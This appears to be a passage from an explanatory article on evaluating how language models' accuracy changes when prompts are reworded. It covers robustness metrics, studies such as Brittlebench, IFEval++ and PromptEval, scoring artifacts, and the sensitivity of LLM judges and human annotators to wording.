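A model that ignored most of each request could do very well in such a test. If it recognised the landlord's letter and always wrote three sentences, it would pass on all five of the tenant's wordings. But it would still write three sentences if the tenant asked for two. The test therefore also needs edits that change the meaning, and a good model must change its response to match.

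In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested six models on 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode: GPT-4.1, o4-mini-high, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. They replaced a decisive word with its opposite, such as "max" with "min", up to ten times in succession. They ran the models' programs on the tests for the original problem, so a program that passed had solved the old problem instead of the new one. Only 54% of the outputs reflected the change, and the reasoning models did no better than the others.

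The models seem to have recognised familiar problems, partly from the name of the function they had to write. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced this name with a neutral one, the median share of programs that still passed the old tests fell from 46% to 34%. When the name was kept, about 85% of programs passed even after the researchers deleted much of the problem's text. They say they deleted 90%, but they also describe each of the ten steps as removing a tenth of the remaining text, which would leave about 35%. Either way, the models were filling in details that the prompt no longer contained. A test with only equivalent wordings would not distinguish this from robustness.

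The 54% is a rough figure. A program that fails the old tests may be broken rather than a solution to the new problem, and 8% to 15% of the unedited problems also went unsolved. Some one-word edits may also have left the correct output unchanged. Both uncertainties disappear if each edited task has a different correct answer from the original and the model gets credit only for solving both versions. In the tenant's transcript, the tester can change "two no sorry three sentences" to "three no sorry two sentences", which uses the same words but changes the correct length from three sentences to two.

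### What to report

The tester records the answers in a table with a row for each item and a column for each wording. In the small example below, 1 means right and 0 means wrong.

| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | Item mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Item 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
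| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |

The model would score 75% on a benchmark that happened to use wording A and 25% on one that used wording C. Several measures summarise the whole table.

| Measure | Definition | Here | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | Average over all items and wordings | 0.5625 | How often is the model right for a wording picked at random from the set? |
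| Worst-wording accuracy | Accuracy under the least favourable wording | 0.25 | How well does the model serve people who always ask in that way? |
| Spread | Accuracy under the best wording minus accuracy under the worst | 0.50 | How far could the choice of wording move a reported score? |
| All-wordings accuracy | Share of items right under every wording | 0.25 | On how many items can people ask in any of these ways and get a right answer? |
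| Consistency | Share of items right under a reference wording that stay right under another | 0.67 | If the model passes the standard test, will it also cope with a rewording? |
| Rank correlation | Agreement between the orders in which two wordings rank several models | – | Would another wording make a different model the winner? |

Mean accuracy depends on the mix of wordings. If 99 of 100 wordings are in standard English and one is in Indian English, complete failure on the Indian English wording lowers the mean by only one percentage point. A tester who cares about a group of users should report accuracy on that group's wordings separately.

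All-wordings accuracy can never be higher than worst-wording accuracy. The two are equal in this table because the only item that is right under C is right under every wording, but they can also differ widely. Suppose a model gets 75% of items right under each of four wordings but fails a different quarter of the items each time. Its worst-wording accuracy is 75% and its spread is zero, but its all-wordings accuracy is also zero because it gets no item right under all four. Cao and colleagues averaged each request's worst result, which is the same as all-wordings accuracy when answers are scored only as right or wrong.

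Consistency depends on which wording is the reference. With A as the reference, three items start out right. Two of them stay right under B, one under C and all three under D, for an average of 0.67. With C as the reference, consistency is 1.00, because the only item that was right stays right under every other wording. *AutoEvoEval* (2025) reports consistency under combined changes of structure and meaning, some of which may not be equivalent to the original. Llama-3.1-8B averages 0.42, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 score between 0.80 and 0.90. *Fragile Reasoning* instead counts "flips", which are items that are right in the original version and wrong in the reworded one. Neither measure counts items that are wrong in the original and right after rewording.

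The usual rank correlation is Kendall's τ. For every pair of models, the tester checks whether two wordings put them in the same order. If they do so for P pairs and disagree for Q pairs, and there are no ties,

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q).

A rank correlation such as Kendall's tau is 1 when two wordings rank the models identically and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Kendall's W measures agreement across many wordings and runs from 0 to 1. On ten simple language tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found values of W between 0.27 and 0.54, which means weak agreement. On one task from BIG-bench Hard, a model called T0pp came first of 11 under one instruction and ninth under another. Models that are almost equally good will change places by chance, so low agreement matters most when the models' scores clearly differ.

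Developers who write the instruction themselves need only the best wording, so Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that they use a model's maximum accuracy across wordings. Companies that present a new model are advised to use mean accuracy. The two measures can differ greatly. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b both reached 74% with their best instruction, but averaged 17% and 15% across all instructions. The highest score among many wordings is partly due to luck, so the developer should confirm it on new items.

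### Splitting the variance

The results in the table vary for two reasons. Some items are harder than others, and the same item can be right under one wording and wrong under another. To separate the two, let Yᵢⱼ be the result for item i under wording j, let mᵢ be the mean for item i, and let m be the mean of the whole table. Each result's distance from the overall mean is

Yᵢⱼ − m = (mᵢ − m) + (Yᵢⱼ − mᵢ).

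Square both sides and average over the table. The left side becomes the total variance. On the right, the cross term 2(mᵢ − m)(Yᵢⱼ − mᵢ) averages to zero, because the results for an item lie as far above its own mean as below it in total. What remains is

Var(Y) = variance of the item means + mean within-item variance.

When results are 0 or 1, the total variance is m(1 − m) and the variance within item i is mᵢ(1 − mᵢ). For the table above:

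- The total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246.
- The item means are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, and their variance is 0.137.
- The within-item variances are 0, 0.1875, 0.25 and 0, and their mean is 0.109.

The within-item share is therefore 0.109 / 0.246, so changes of wording account for 44% of the variation and differences in item difficulty account for the other 56%.

The tester can divide the 0.109 further when the columns mean the same thing for every item. Let wⱼ be the accuracy under wording j. Then

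Yᵢⱼ − mᵢ = (wⱼ − m) + (Yᵢⱼ − mᵢ − wⱼ + m).

The term wⱼ − m is the overall effect of a wording, or how much better or worse it does than average. Its variance is the variance of the four accuracies 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.75, which is 0.043. The remaining 0.066 is the interaction between wording and item. For example, wording C makes the model fail items 2 and 3 but does not affect items 1 and 4.

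A developer can avoid the bad wordings if the overall effect dominates. But if the interaction is larger, no wording is good for everything, so advice on how to phrase requests will not help much. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, put the interaction at 54% on average for four models from two families, and above 70% on some tasks.

Sadrieh calculated the interaction from gaps instead of variances. He took the gap between the best and worst result for each item, averaged these gaps, and calculated how much of the average the spread could explain. In the small table, the gaps are 0, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.50. The spread is also 0.50, so there is no interaction by this method, whereas by the variance method the interaction makes up 61% of the within-item part. Sadrieh's method counts an interaction only when items differ in which wording is best or worst, and here A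 is never worse than C. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

The within-item part also contains run-to-run noise. In the earlier example of a model that is right 90% of the time whatever the wording, a large test with one run per wording has an expected within-item share of 75% with four wordings and 87.5% with eight. All of this is noise. Romanou and colleagues reported shares of up to about half, but they ran each prompt once, so they treat their figures as upper limits on the effect of wording. With several runs per prompt, a tester can estimate the noise and subtract it.

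The within-item share can also be large when very little varies, because it is a proportion. Suppose a model gets 99 of 100 items right under all four wordings and the last one right under two of them. The share is about 50%, although the spread is only one point. Items that the model always fails, on the other hand, have zero within-item variance and make the model look stable. Sadrieh therefore also reports the within-item variance for solvable items only, those the model gets right under at least one wording. In the small table, leaving out item 4 raises this variance from 0.109 to 0.146.

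### How many wordings are enough

A moderate number of wordings is enough to estimate mean accuracy. If the accuracies under different wordings have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average over k randomly chosen wordings has a standard error of about 5/√k points, or 1 point for 25 wordings. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for estimating how many wordings a given test needs.

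Worst-case measures never settle in this way, because every additional wording can only lower the minimum. Cao and colleagues calculated how Llama-2-70b-chat's scores would change with fewer wordings per request:

| Wordings per request | Average of worst scores | Average of best scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2% | 29.2% | 0 |
| 2 | 21.0% | 37.3% | 16.3 |
| 5 | 14.0% | 47.6% | 33.6 |
| 10 | 9.9% | 54.1% | 44.2 |
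| 11 | 9.4% | 54.9% | 45.5 |

In one study, the eleventh wording of a task still widened the gap in scores by 1.3 points. The increases were shrinking slowly, so another ten wordings would probably add several points more, although the study concludes that the scores level off and that ten paraphrases are enough. Some of the gap may be noise in the answers or the judging, since the lowest of eleven noisy scores lies below the average even when all eleven prompts are identical. Worst-case scores and spreads from two studies are comparable only if both used the same number of wordings.

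Cao and colleagues tried to predict the worst wording in advance, which would save testers a lot of work, but they failed. Almost no wording was the worst for all seven of their models. Perplexity did not help either, because its correlation with the score was positive about as often as it was negative. They also showed four models pairs of wordings and asked which wording in each pair would let the model answer better. Three of the models chose correctly about half the time, and Llama-2-70b-chat did so 53% of the time.

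Testers can save money by running only some of the combinations of wording and item. To estimate mean accuracy for OpenAI's models, Mizrahi and colleagues gave each item one randomly chosen instruction and repeated this 20 times. Each round costs no more than an ordinary test with one wording.

PromptEval, a method from Maia Polo and colleagues, estimates a model's accuracy under every wording from a small part of the full table of items and wordings. Suppose there are 250 items and 100 wordings, which makes 25,000 cells, and you can collect only 500 answers, as many as two ordinary tests produce. That gives five answers per wording. Averaging those five would give errors of about 20 points, and the spread between wordings would be mostly noise.

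PromptEval works as follows. It picks cells so that every wording gets about the same number of answers, and so does every item. It then fits a formula from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who have answered different questions:

P(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aⱼ − bᵢ))).

Here aⱼ stands for how favourable wording j is and bᵢ for how hard item i is. With difficulty accounted for, a wording that did badly on five hard items no longer looks worse than one that did well on five easy items. For each wording, the method combines the observed results with the predicted probabilities for the missing cells. More elaborate versions also use a numerical description of each wording's text, so that results for one wording help estimate results for similar ones.

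Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on complete tables, including one for 15 open models with 100 templates on MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They recommend reporting the median score to describe a typical wording, the 95% quantile to show what an expert prompt writer might achieve, and the 5% quantile to show what an inexperienced user might get. Unlike the minimum, the 5% quantile does not keep falling as the tester adds wordings of the same kind. Estimates of the median were accurate with 200 answers, less than 1% of the average MMLU subject's table. The extreme quantiles needed more answers, and the researchers estimate that getting good results overall takes as much work as two to four ordinary tests.

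The complete tables also showed that averaging can hide the effect of wording. Within a subject, the spread in scores between templates was typically around ten points. When scores were averaged over all subjects, the spread was much smaller, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. The templates differed mainly in layout, such as colons and dashes, so the results provide little evidence about regional or spoken wording.

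PromptEval's formula gives each wording a single value, aⱼ, that applies to all items, so it can capture little of the interaction between wordings and items that Sadrieh found to be large. It can estimate how accurate a model is under each wording, but not which items the model gets right under all of them. To measure all-wordings accuracy or the within-item share, a tester has to collect an answer for every wording of each item. With 1,000 answers in total, that could mean testing 80 items under ten wordings each and using the remaining 200 answers for repeats.

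## What these tests find, and how much comes from the scoring

Recent models handle fluent paraphrases of a question well, but damaged text much less well. The broadest evidence comes from Brittlebench, in which Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA), and the other two are GSM8K (math word problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks). The researchers damaged words or spacing, padded the prompt with stray characters, added text such as a persona or an emotional appeal, or had GPT-4o paraphrase the question.

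The table gives each model's average accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmarks and the points it lost to some of these edits. The last column gives the points lost to the most harmful of three kinds of paraphrase.

| Model | Original accuracy | Typing errors | Small words deleted | Runs of extra spaces | Added quotation marks | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
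| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 10.5 | gained 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 21.6 | gained 1.8 |

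Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by at most 0.38 points. The largest drop, 6.49 points, came from inserting up to ten spaces after about one in ten characters, which no user would do. Typing errors in about half of the words lowered the score by only 4.28 points.

Deleting small words, such as "of" and "the", is the closest of these edits to second-language English, where speakers often leave out articles and prepositions. It lowered every model's score by between 4.6 and 8.3 points. Few people leave out that many small words, and the deletion sometimes makes a question ambiguous, so these figures probably overstate the loss for real users. But they do show that the small losses from GPT-4o's paraphrases are a poor guide to losses on less standard English. Besides the paraphrases' standardised language, Romanou and colleagues suggest another reason for the small losses, which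 is that models may do better on text that a model wrote.

GPT-5 seems to be an exception because it lost 4.6 to 5.7 points to paraphrases. But it also lost about 4 points when the researchers added a persona or an emotional appeal, and 3.7 points when they put spaces around punctuation marks, which lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1 points. Losses of similar size under so many different edits suggest a common cause, perhaps in how the runs were set up, rather than a particular weakness with paraphrases. The researchers also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to save money, and they describe its results as a lower bound on what it can do.

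### What the headline figures measure

Romanou and colleagues report that these edits lower average performance by up to about 21%. That figure matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when the prompt had five quotation marks at each end. Unreadable answers probably explain more of this drop than lost knowledge does. The researchers told the models to put the letter of their answer between two markers, and a program read only that letter. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the same model scored 33.1% without the quotation marks and 10.7% with them. Guessing among four or five options would give 20% to 25%, so many outputs probably had no letter between the markers, though a person might still find an answer in them.

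Scoring matters even more on HumanEval, where performance collapsed almost completely under word-level damage. The models copied the damage into their programs, such as "numbe r" for "number", and a program with that error does not run even if its logic is correct. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B lost a lot of accuracy, especially when the prompt had padding, while Llama 3.3 70B lost little and improved under some edits.

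A single kind of edit changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. To see how large these changes were, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is how many places each model moves. With six models, one swap between neighbours gives ρ = 0.94. Spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, or between one and two such swaps. Quotation marks and line breaks gave 0.63 to 0.67, a much larger reshuffle. Some of the smaller changes are probably chance, since the two 70B Llama models differ by less than two points on average.

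The within-item share was about half for most open models and above a quarter for the commercial ones, though this includes run-to-run noise and edits unrelated to how people ask. It was above half on MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues think that many models have reached a similar level on these two, so sensitivity to wording now accounts for much of the difference between them. Guessing could also raise the share on GPQA, whose science questions are very hard, because a model that can't work out the answer may not pick the same option each time.

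Real requests often combine several unusual features. Applying two edits to the same MMLU questions cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, and the result depended on which edit came first. Step-by-step reasoning helped only a little. On the most harmful word-level edits, it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from 2.79 points to 2.38.

### Synonyms that change the question

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* seems to contradict the finding that paraphrases do little harm. Across 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.72 points, while changing sentence structure lowered it by 1.64. The researchers conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on grammar.

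But many of the synonyms seem to have made the questions harder. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", became "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student who knows Maslow's theory by its name would also find the reworded version harder. The model that wrote the synonyms was instructed to keep technical terms, but it evidently did not always do so.

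Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points on MMLU to these synonyms. In Brittlebench, the same model lost an average of 0.8 points over six benchmarks, including MMLU, when GPT-4o replaced words in the questions. The different mix of benchmarks seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Romanou and colleagues had three people rate GPT-4o's paraphrases, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Faulty synonyms would explain the gap, and also why larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU (the correlation between size and loss was 0.84). Replacing a term like "Hierarchy of needs" lowers a model's accuracy only if the model had learned the term. Llama 3.2 1B started at 25.7%, about the level of guessing, and lost 0.9 points.

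The other two benchmarks are better evidence about wording. SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the researchers left the answer in each passage unchanged. The average score for overlap with the correct answer fell by 3.4 points with synonyms and 2.7 with new sentence structures, and the drop tended to be smaller for larger models. AMEGA consists of open questions about clinical cases, with each case scored out of 50 points. Synonyms lowered the average score by 1.25 points and new sentence structures lowered it by 0.54.

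Rankings changed less than in Brittlebench. Kendall's rank correlation between the original order of the 23 models and their order with synonyms was 0.98 on MMLU, 0.93 on SQuAD and 0.89 on AMEGA. On MMLU, the rewording made the test harder for nearly all the models without changing which did best. Their MMLU scores ranged from 13% to 86%, and models so far apart rarely change places.

Faulty synonyms are a particular risk in medicine. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reworded questions from MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical exam questions. A program replaced medical terms with their closest match in a biomedical vocabulary, so that "fever" became "pyrexia". It also replaced "auscultation", the act of listening to the chest, with "stethoscope", the instrument a doctor uses for it.

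One of Alkaeed's examples shows both ways to fail. The patient is a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest, and the prompt asks for the diagnosis in a fixed format with the labels "answer" and "explanation". With the original wording, the model correctly chose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and used the right labels. With new vocabulary, it gave the same diagnosis but used different labels. With a new sentence structure, it incorrectly chose pulmonary oedema and also used the wrong labels.

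Alkaeed concludes that models usually tolerate new words but often fail when the structure changes, the opposite of the pattern in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. The two studies made different kinds of changes, so neither establishes a general rule about vocabulary and grammar. Alkaeed also tested old models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and two medical models, BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, of an earlier type not built for conversation. The warning that specialist training does not guarantee stable advice is reasonable, but these results can't be used to estimate how often a model from late 2026 would change a diagnosis when a prompt is reworded.

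### Instructions that a program can check

Multiple-choice questions test knowledge more than the ability to follow instructions. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) expanded IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with constraints a program can check, such as a minimum word count. They added nine "cousin" prompts for each original and tested 46 models on the expanded benchmark, IFEval++.

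Their measure is called reliable@k. For a group of k prompts with responses y₁ to yₖ,

reliable@k = 1 if pass(y₁) + … + pass(yₖ) = k, and 0 otherwise,

where pass is 1 if a response meets the constraints and 0 if it does not. The reported figure is the average over all groups. If the k prompts are equivalent wordings, this is the same as all-wordings accuracy.

But only a third of the cousin prompts are equivalent to the original. One IFEval prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. One cousin rephrases the prompt and keeps that minimum. A second also asks for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs, though the program still checks only the word count. Another asks for around 450 words, which is a different task because a 900-word post satisfies "at least 400" but not "around 450".

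The table below separates the results for the three kinds of cousin prompt to show the effect of rephrasing on its own. Each middle column gives the share of groups in which a model passed the original prompt and all three cousins of one kind.

| Model | Original only | With rephrasings | With added constraints | With changed constraints or tasks | All ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
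| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

Dong and colleagues report relative drops of up to 61.8% between scores on the original prompts and scores on all ten versions. The largest drop was for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. With rephrasings alone, its score fell by 16.6 points, or 29%. GPT-5 lost 5.5 points to rephrasings, 9.4 to added constraints and 7.2 to changed constraints. Rephrasings did the least harm in all four models, but they still made GPT-5 fail at least once in about 10% of prompt groups.

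Some of this loss may come from random variation between runs rather than sensitivity to wording, since a model has more chances to fail on four prompts than on one. Dong and colleagues limited this variation by turning off randomness by default.

The cousin prompts were probably sound. GPT-5-mini checked each one along with its scoring code, and in a trial it caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately faulty prompts. It also flagged about 10% of the original IFEval prompts. Many of those were flawed or ambiguous, so the researchers corrected them before testing.

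Small changes in the task can also matter. In an earlier trial, Dong and colleagues gave 48 prompts with length limits to Qwen3-8B and varied the limit in steps of ten words. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures, even though the second limit is slightly easier to meet. A user would reasonably find that unreliable, but it is not sensitivity to wording, because the task itself has changed.

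### The case against the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to wording that other researchers have reported comes from rigid scoring. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the answers in two ways.

For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method was log-likelihood scoring, in which the model doesn't write an answer at all. For a question q with options a₁, a₂ and so on, the tester calculates how probable the model finds each option as a continuation of the question and counts

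argmaxᵢ log P(aᵢ | q)

as its choice. This is cheap, but a chat model may be about to write "The answer is…" or repeat part of the question. The bare options are then all improbable, and their order can depend on details of the template. In the second method, the model wrote a reply, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether it matched the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was 0.005 and accuracy averaged about 90%, so the model could still answer most of the questions when a template labeled the options with numbers instead of letters.

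Rankings became more stable too. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates, for the same models under both methods.

| Benchmark | Models | Rigid scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

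The MATH results are especially persuasive evidence that the stability did not come from a lenient judge. The rule-based program for MATH simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, so it can recognise a correct answer in many forms, and its scores were as stable as the judge's. On ARC-Challenge, a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave almost the same averages and standard deviations as the main judge. Human annotators also largely agreed with the main judge.

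*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026), a study of answer wording, supports the same view. The researchers trained one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so both sets should have learned the same facts. With log-likelihood scoring on an easy set of science questions, the English model with 1 billion parameters scored 71.6% and the Spanish one 66.3%. When the two models wrote out their answers, the gap disappeared, with scores of 33.1% and 33.2%. Both scores were lower because it is much harder for such small models to produce an answer that matches the expected one word for word.

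Janeiro and colleagues then wrote several paraphrases of each option and scored the option by its most probable version:

sᵢ = maxⱼ log P(aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ | q).

This reduced the gaps between models with the same knowledge to less than a point. They also tried rewording only the correct option, which raised the accuracy of the smallest English model by about 8 points. Part of that rise is automatic, because the best of several versions cannot score lower than the original. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by about 12 points for the same reason. Their main method avoids this problem by treating every option the same way.

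### What remains under better scoring

Hua and colleagues show convincingly that log-likelihood scoring can produce very large differences that users would never see. Their results do not show that wording has little effect on the answers, because their 12 templates, all written by GPT-4o, change the instruction, the option labels and the way of requesting an answer, but not the question itself. They did not test what happens when a user puts the whole question in Indian English, leaves out articles or dictates it.

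Average scores can also stay stable while individual answers change between right and wrong. For each of the six benchmarks, the researchers had human annotators mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Only 73% of all the questions had the same result every time. For Gemma 2, the share was 86% on ARC-Challenge, 80% on OpenbookQA and 52% on GPQA. For GPT-4.1-mini, it was 88% on SimpleQA (short factual questions), 68% on MATH and 66% on NarrativeQA (questions about stories).

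Gemma 2 got about one ARC-Challenge question in seven right under some templates and wrong under others, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so its accuracy hardly changed between templates. Hua and colleagues describe the human results as evidence that templates have minimal impact, which is fair for a benchmark's average score but not for a user who asks one question and gets one answer. The 73% includes questions that the model always got wrong, so all-wordings accuracy must be lower than that.

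Not all of these changes mean that the wording made the model get a question wrong that it could otherwise answer reliably. Gemma 2 may have been guessing on many GPQA questions, and any small change can alter a guess. The researchers turned off random sampling, so sampling noise explains few of the changes, at least for the open models.

The scoring objection may partly explain the Brittlebench results. Brittlebench did not use log-likelihood scoring, but its program required the answer in an exact place, and the scores below chance suggest that this mattered for the weakest model. Scoring is a less likely explanation for Claude Opus 4.5, which almost always kept its accuracy under paraphrases but lost four points to typing errors. Counting the answers that the program could not read under each edit would help settle this. In IFEval++, the format is part of what the user asked for, so a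 failure to follow it is a real failure.

SQuAD gives a more direct comparison, because *Same Meaning, Different Scores* marked the same answers in several ways. With synonyms swapped in, Llama 3.3 70B lost 5.1 points when an answer had to match exactly, 3.5 when it got credit for overlapping words, and 1.9 when a program measured similarity in meaning. Exact matching seems to exaggerate the loss, though some remains under the other scores. The drops are not strictly comparable, because the similarity score started at 95.9 and the exact-match score at 82.3.

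### Judges are sensitive to wording too

Replacing rigid scoring with an LLM judge adds another model that has to follow instructions. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took the usual prompts for judging dialogue, answers and summaries, and had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-30B as judges.

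To measure whether a judge gave the same score under all five wordings, they used Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With randomness almost off, five runs of the same prompt gave 0.89. With five different wordings, the average over tasks and judges was 0.40. (The researchers also give an overall figure of 0.24, which does not match their detailed results, but both are far below 0.89.)

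Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, depended heavily on the task. It was 0.69 when judges checked whether an answer followed from a given text, 0.47 when they compared an answer with a correct one, and 0.28 when they rated open-ended replies from 1 to 10. Kappa counts a change from 7 to 8 as much as a change from 2 to 9, which may explain part of the low agreement on ratings. It cannot explain the low agreement on yes-or-no questions about dialogue, which was 0.26 to 0.39.

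Some of the wordings were not fully equivalent. One prompt asks whether a reply is understandable, while its paraphrase asks whether the reply is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a stricter standard. Three human annotators rated how closely the paired prompts asked for the same evaluation, and the average was 76 out of 100, which weakens the claim that only the surface of the prompts changed. Randomness can also lower agreement as much as rewording does. When Subasic and colleagues repeated the same prompt at a common randomness setting (a temperature of 0.7), kappa fell to 0.39.

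Rewording the judging prompt affected model rankings more on some tasks than on others. On SQuAD, the average rank correlation between wordings was only 0.18 for four models, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third place. On one set of dialogues, the order never changed. SQuAD had the least stable ranking even though judgements of whether answers were correct were fairly consistent across wordings. A likely reason is that strong models get similar scores on SQuAD, so a few changed judgements are enough to reorder them.

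As with Gemma 2's answers, the averages hid much of this variation. On the three datasets with public human scores, the judge's correlation with those scores differed by no more than 0.02 between the best wording and the default. A company that checked a judge only against average human opinion would conclude that the wording hardly mattered, even though it changed the judge's judgments of many individual answers.

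Subasic and colleagues recommend using several wordings and keeping a judgement only if more than half of the wordings produce it. This raised the correlation with human scores. On one dataset, for example, it rose from 0.54 with a simple average to 0.63. But the method also removes the difficult cases, since more than 40% of judgements on a rating scale never reached a majority. When the researchers kept those cases and scored them by the average, the method beat the simple average on only one of three datasets.

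These findings weaken Hua and colleagues' argument less than they may seem to. Their judge saw the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched it. They also kept the judge's prompt fixed for each benchmark while they varied the templates for the tested models, and they checked its decisions against people's. The risk is greater for tasks such as summaries, which have no single correct answer. It also affects tests of a model's conduct, such as whether it is honest or flatters the user. If a model appears more flattering under one wording, the tester should also try a second wording of the judge's prompt, in case the judge caused the difference.

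There is little evidence on newer judges. Subasic and colleagues measured whether GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 agreed with each other, which does not show whether GPT-5.1 is less sensitive to the wording of its own instructions.

### How people respond to the same rewordings

If people also change their answers when an instruction is reworded, some apparent weaknesses in models may come from the task. Subasic and colleagues gave their reworded judging prompts to ten paid annotators, who rated 650 examples. Their agreement was 0.80 by Fleiss' kappa, twice the models' average of 0.40, but only 0.63 by Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure.

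Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, asked people and five open models to rate how offensive a text was or to name the emotion in it. Each task had a basic instruction and nine variants. Ten people answered for each combination of text and instruction, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task. Each model answered 100 times.

Because neither task has one correct answer, the researchers compared the distribution of answers under each variant with the distribution under the basic instruction. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q with the average M = (P + Q)/2,

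JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M).

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. These are some of the results for offensiveness:

| Change to the instruction | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| A different conjunction before the last label | 0.31 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Typing errors in the labels | 0.29 | 0.09–0.51 |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.32 | 0.18–0.48 |
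| A request for a confidence score | 0.33 | 0.19–0.43 |
| Finer or coarser labels | 0.35 | 0.35–0.57 |

People appear more sensitive than the models to a trivial change of conjunction, almost certainly because the human samples are small. Two groups of ten people will give somewhat different answers even to the same instruction, while results based on 100 answers from a model vary much less. The human figures stay near 0.3 whatever the change, and this noise could also hide moderate real effects. A fairer comparison would have calculated each model's divergence from ten of its 100 answers, drawn at random.

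The differences between variants are more informative. Over both tasks, the standard deviation was 0.03 for the human figures and 0.14 for the models' figures. Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and reversed labels affect people less than models. This fits the large shifts in some models, such as 0.51 for Falcon3-7B with misspelt labels and 0.48 for Mixtral-8x7B with reversed labels. Llama 3.3 70B was the most stable model on average, with shifts of 0.09 for misspelt labels and 0.18 for reversed labels.

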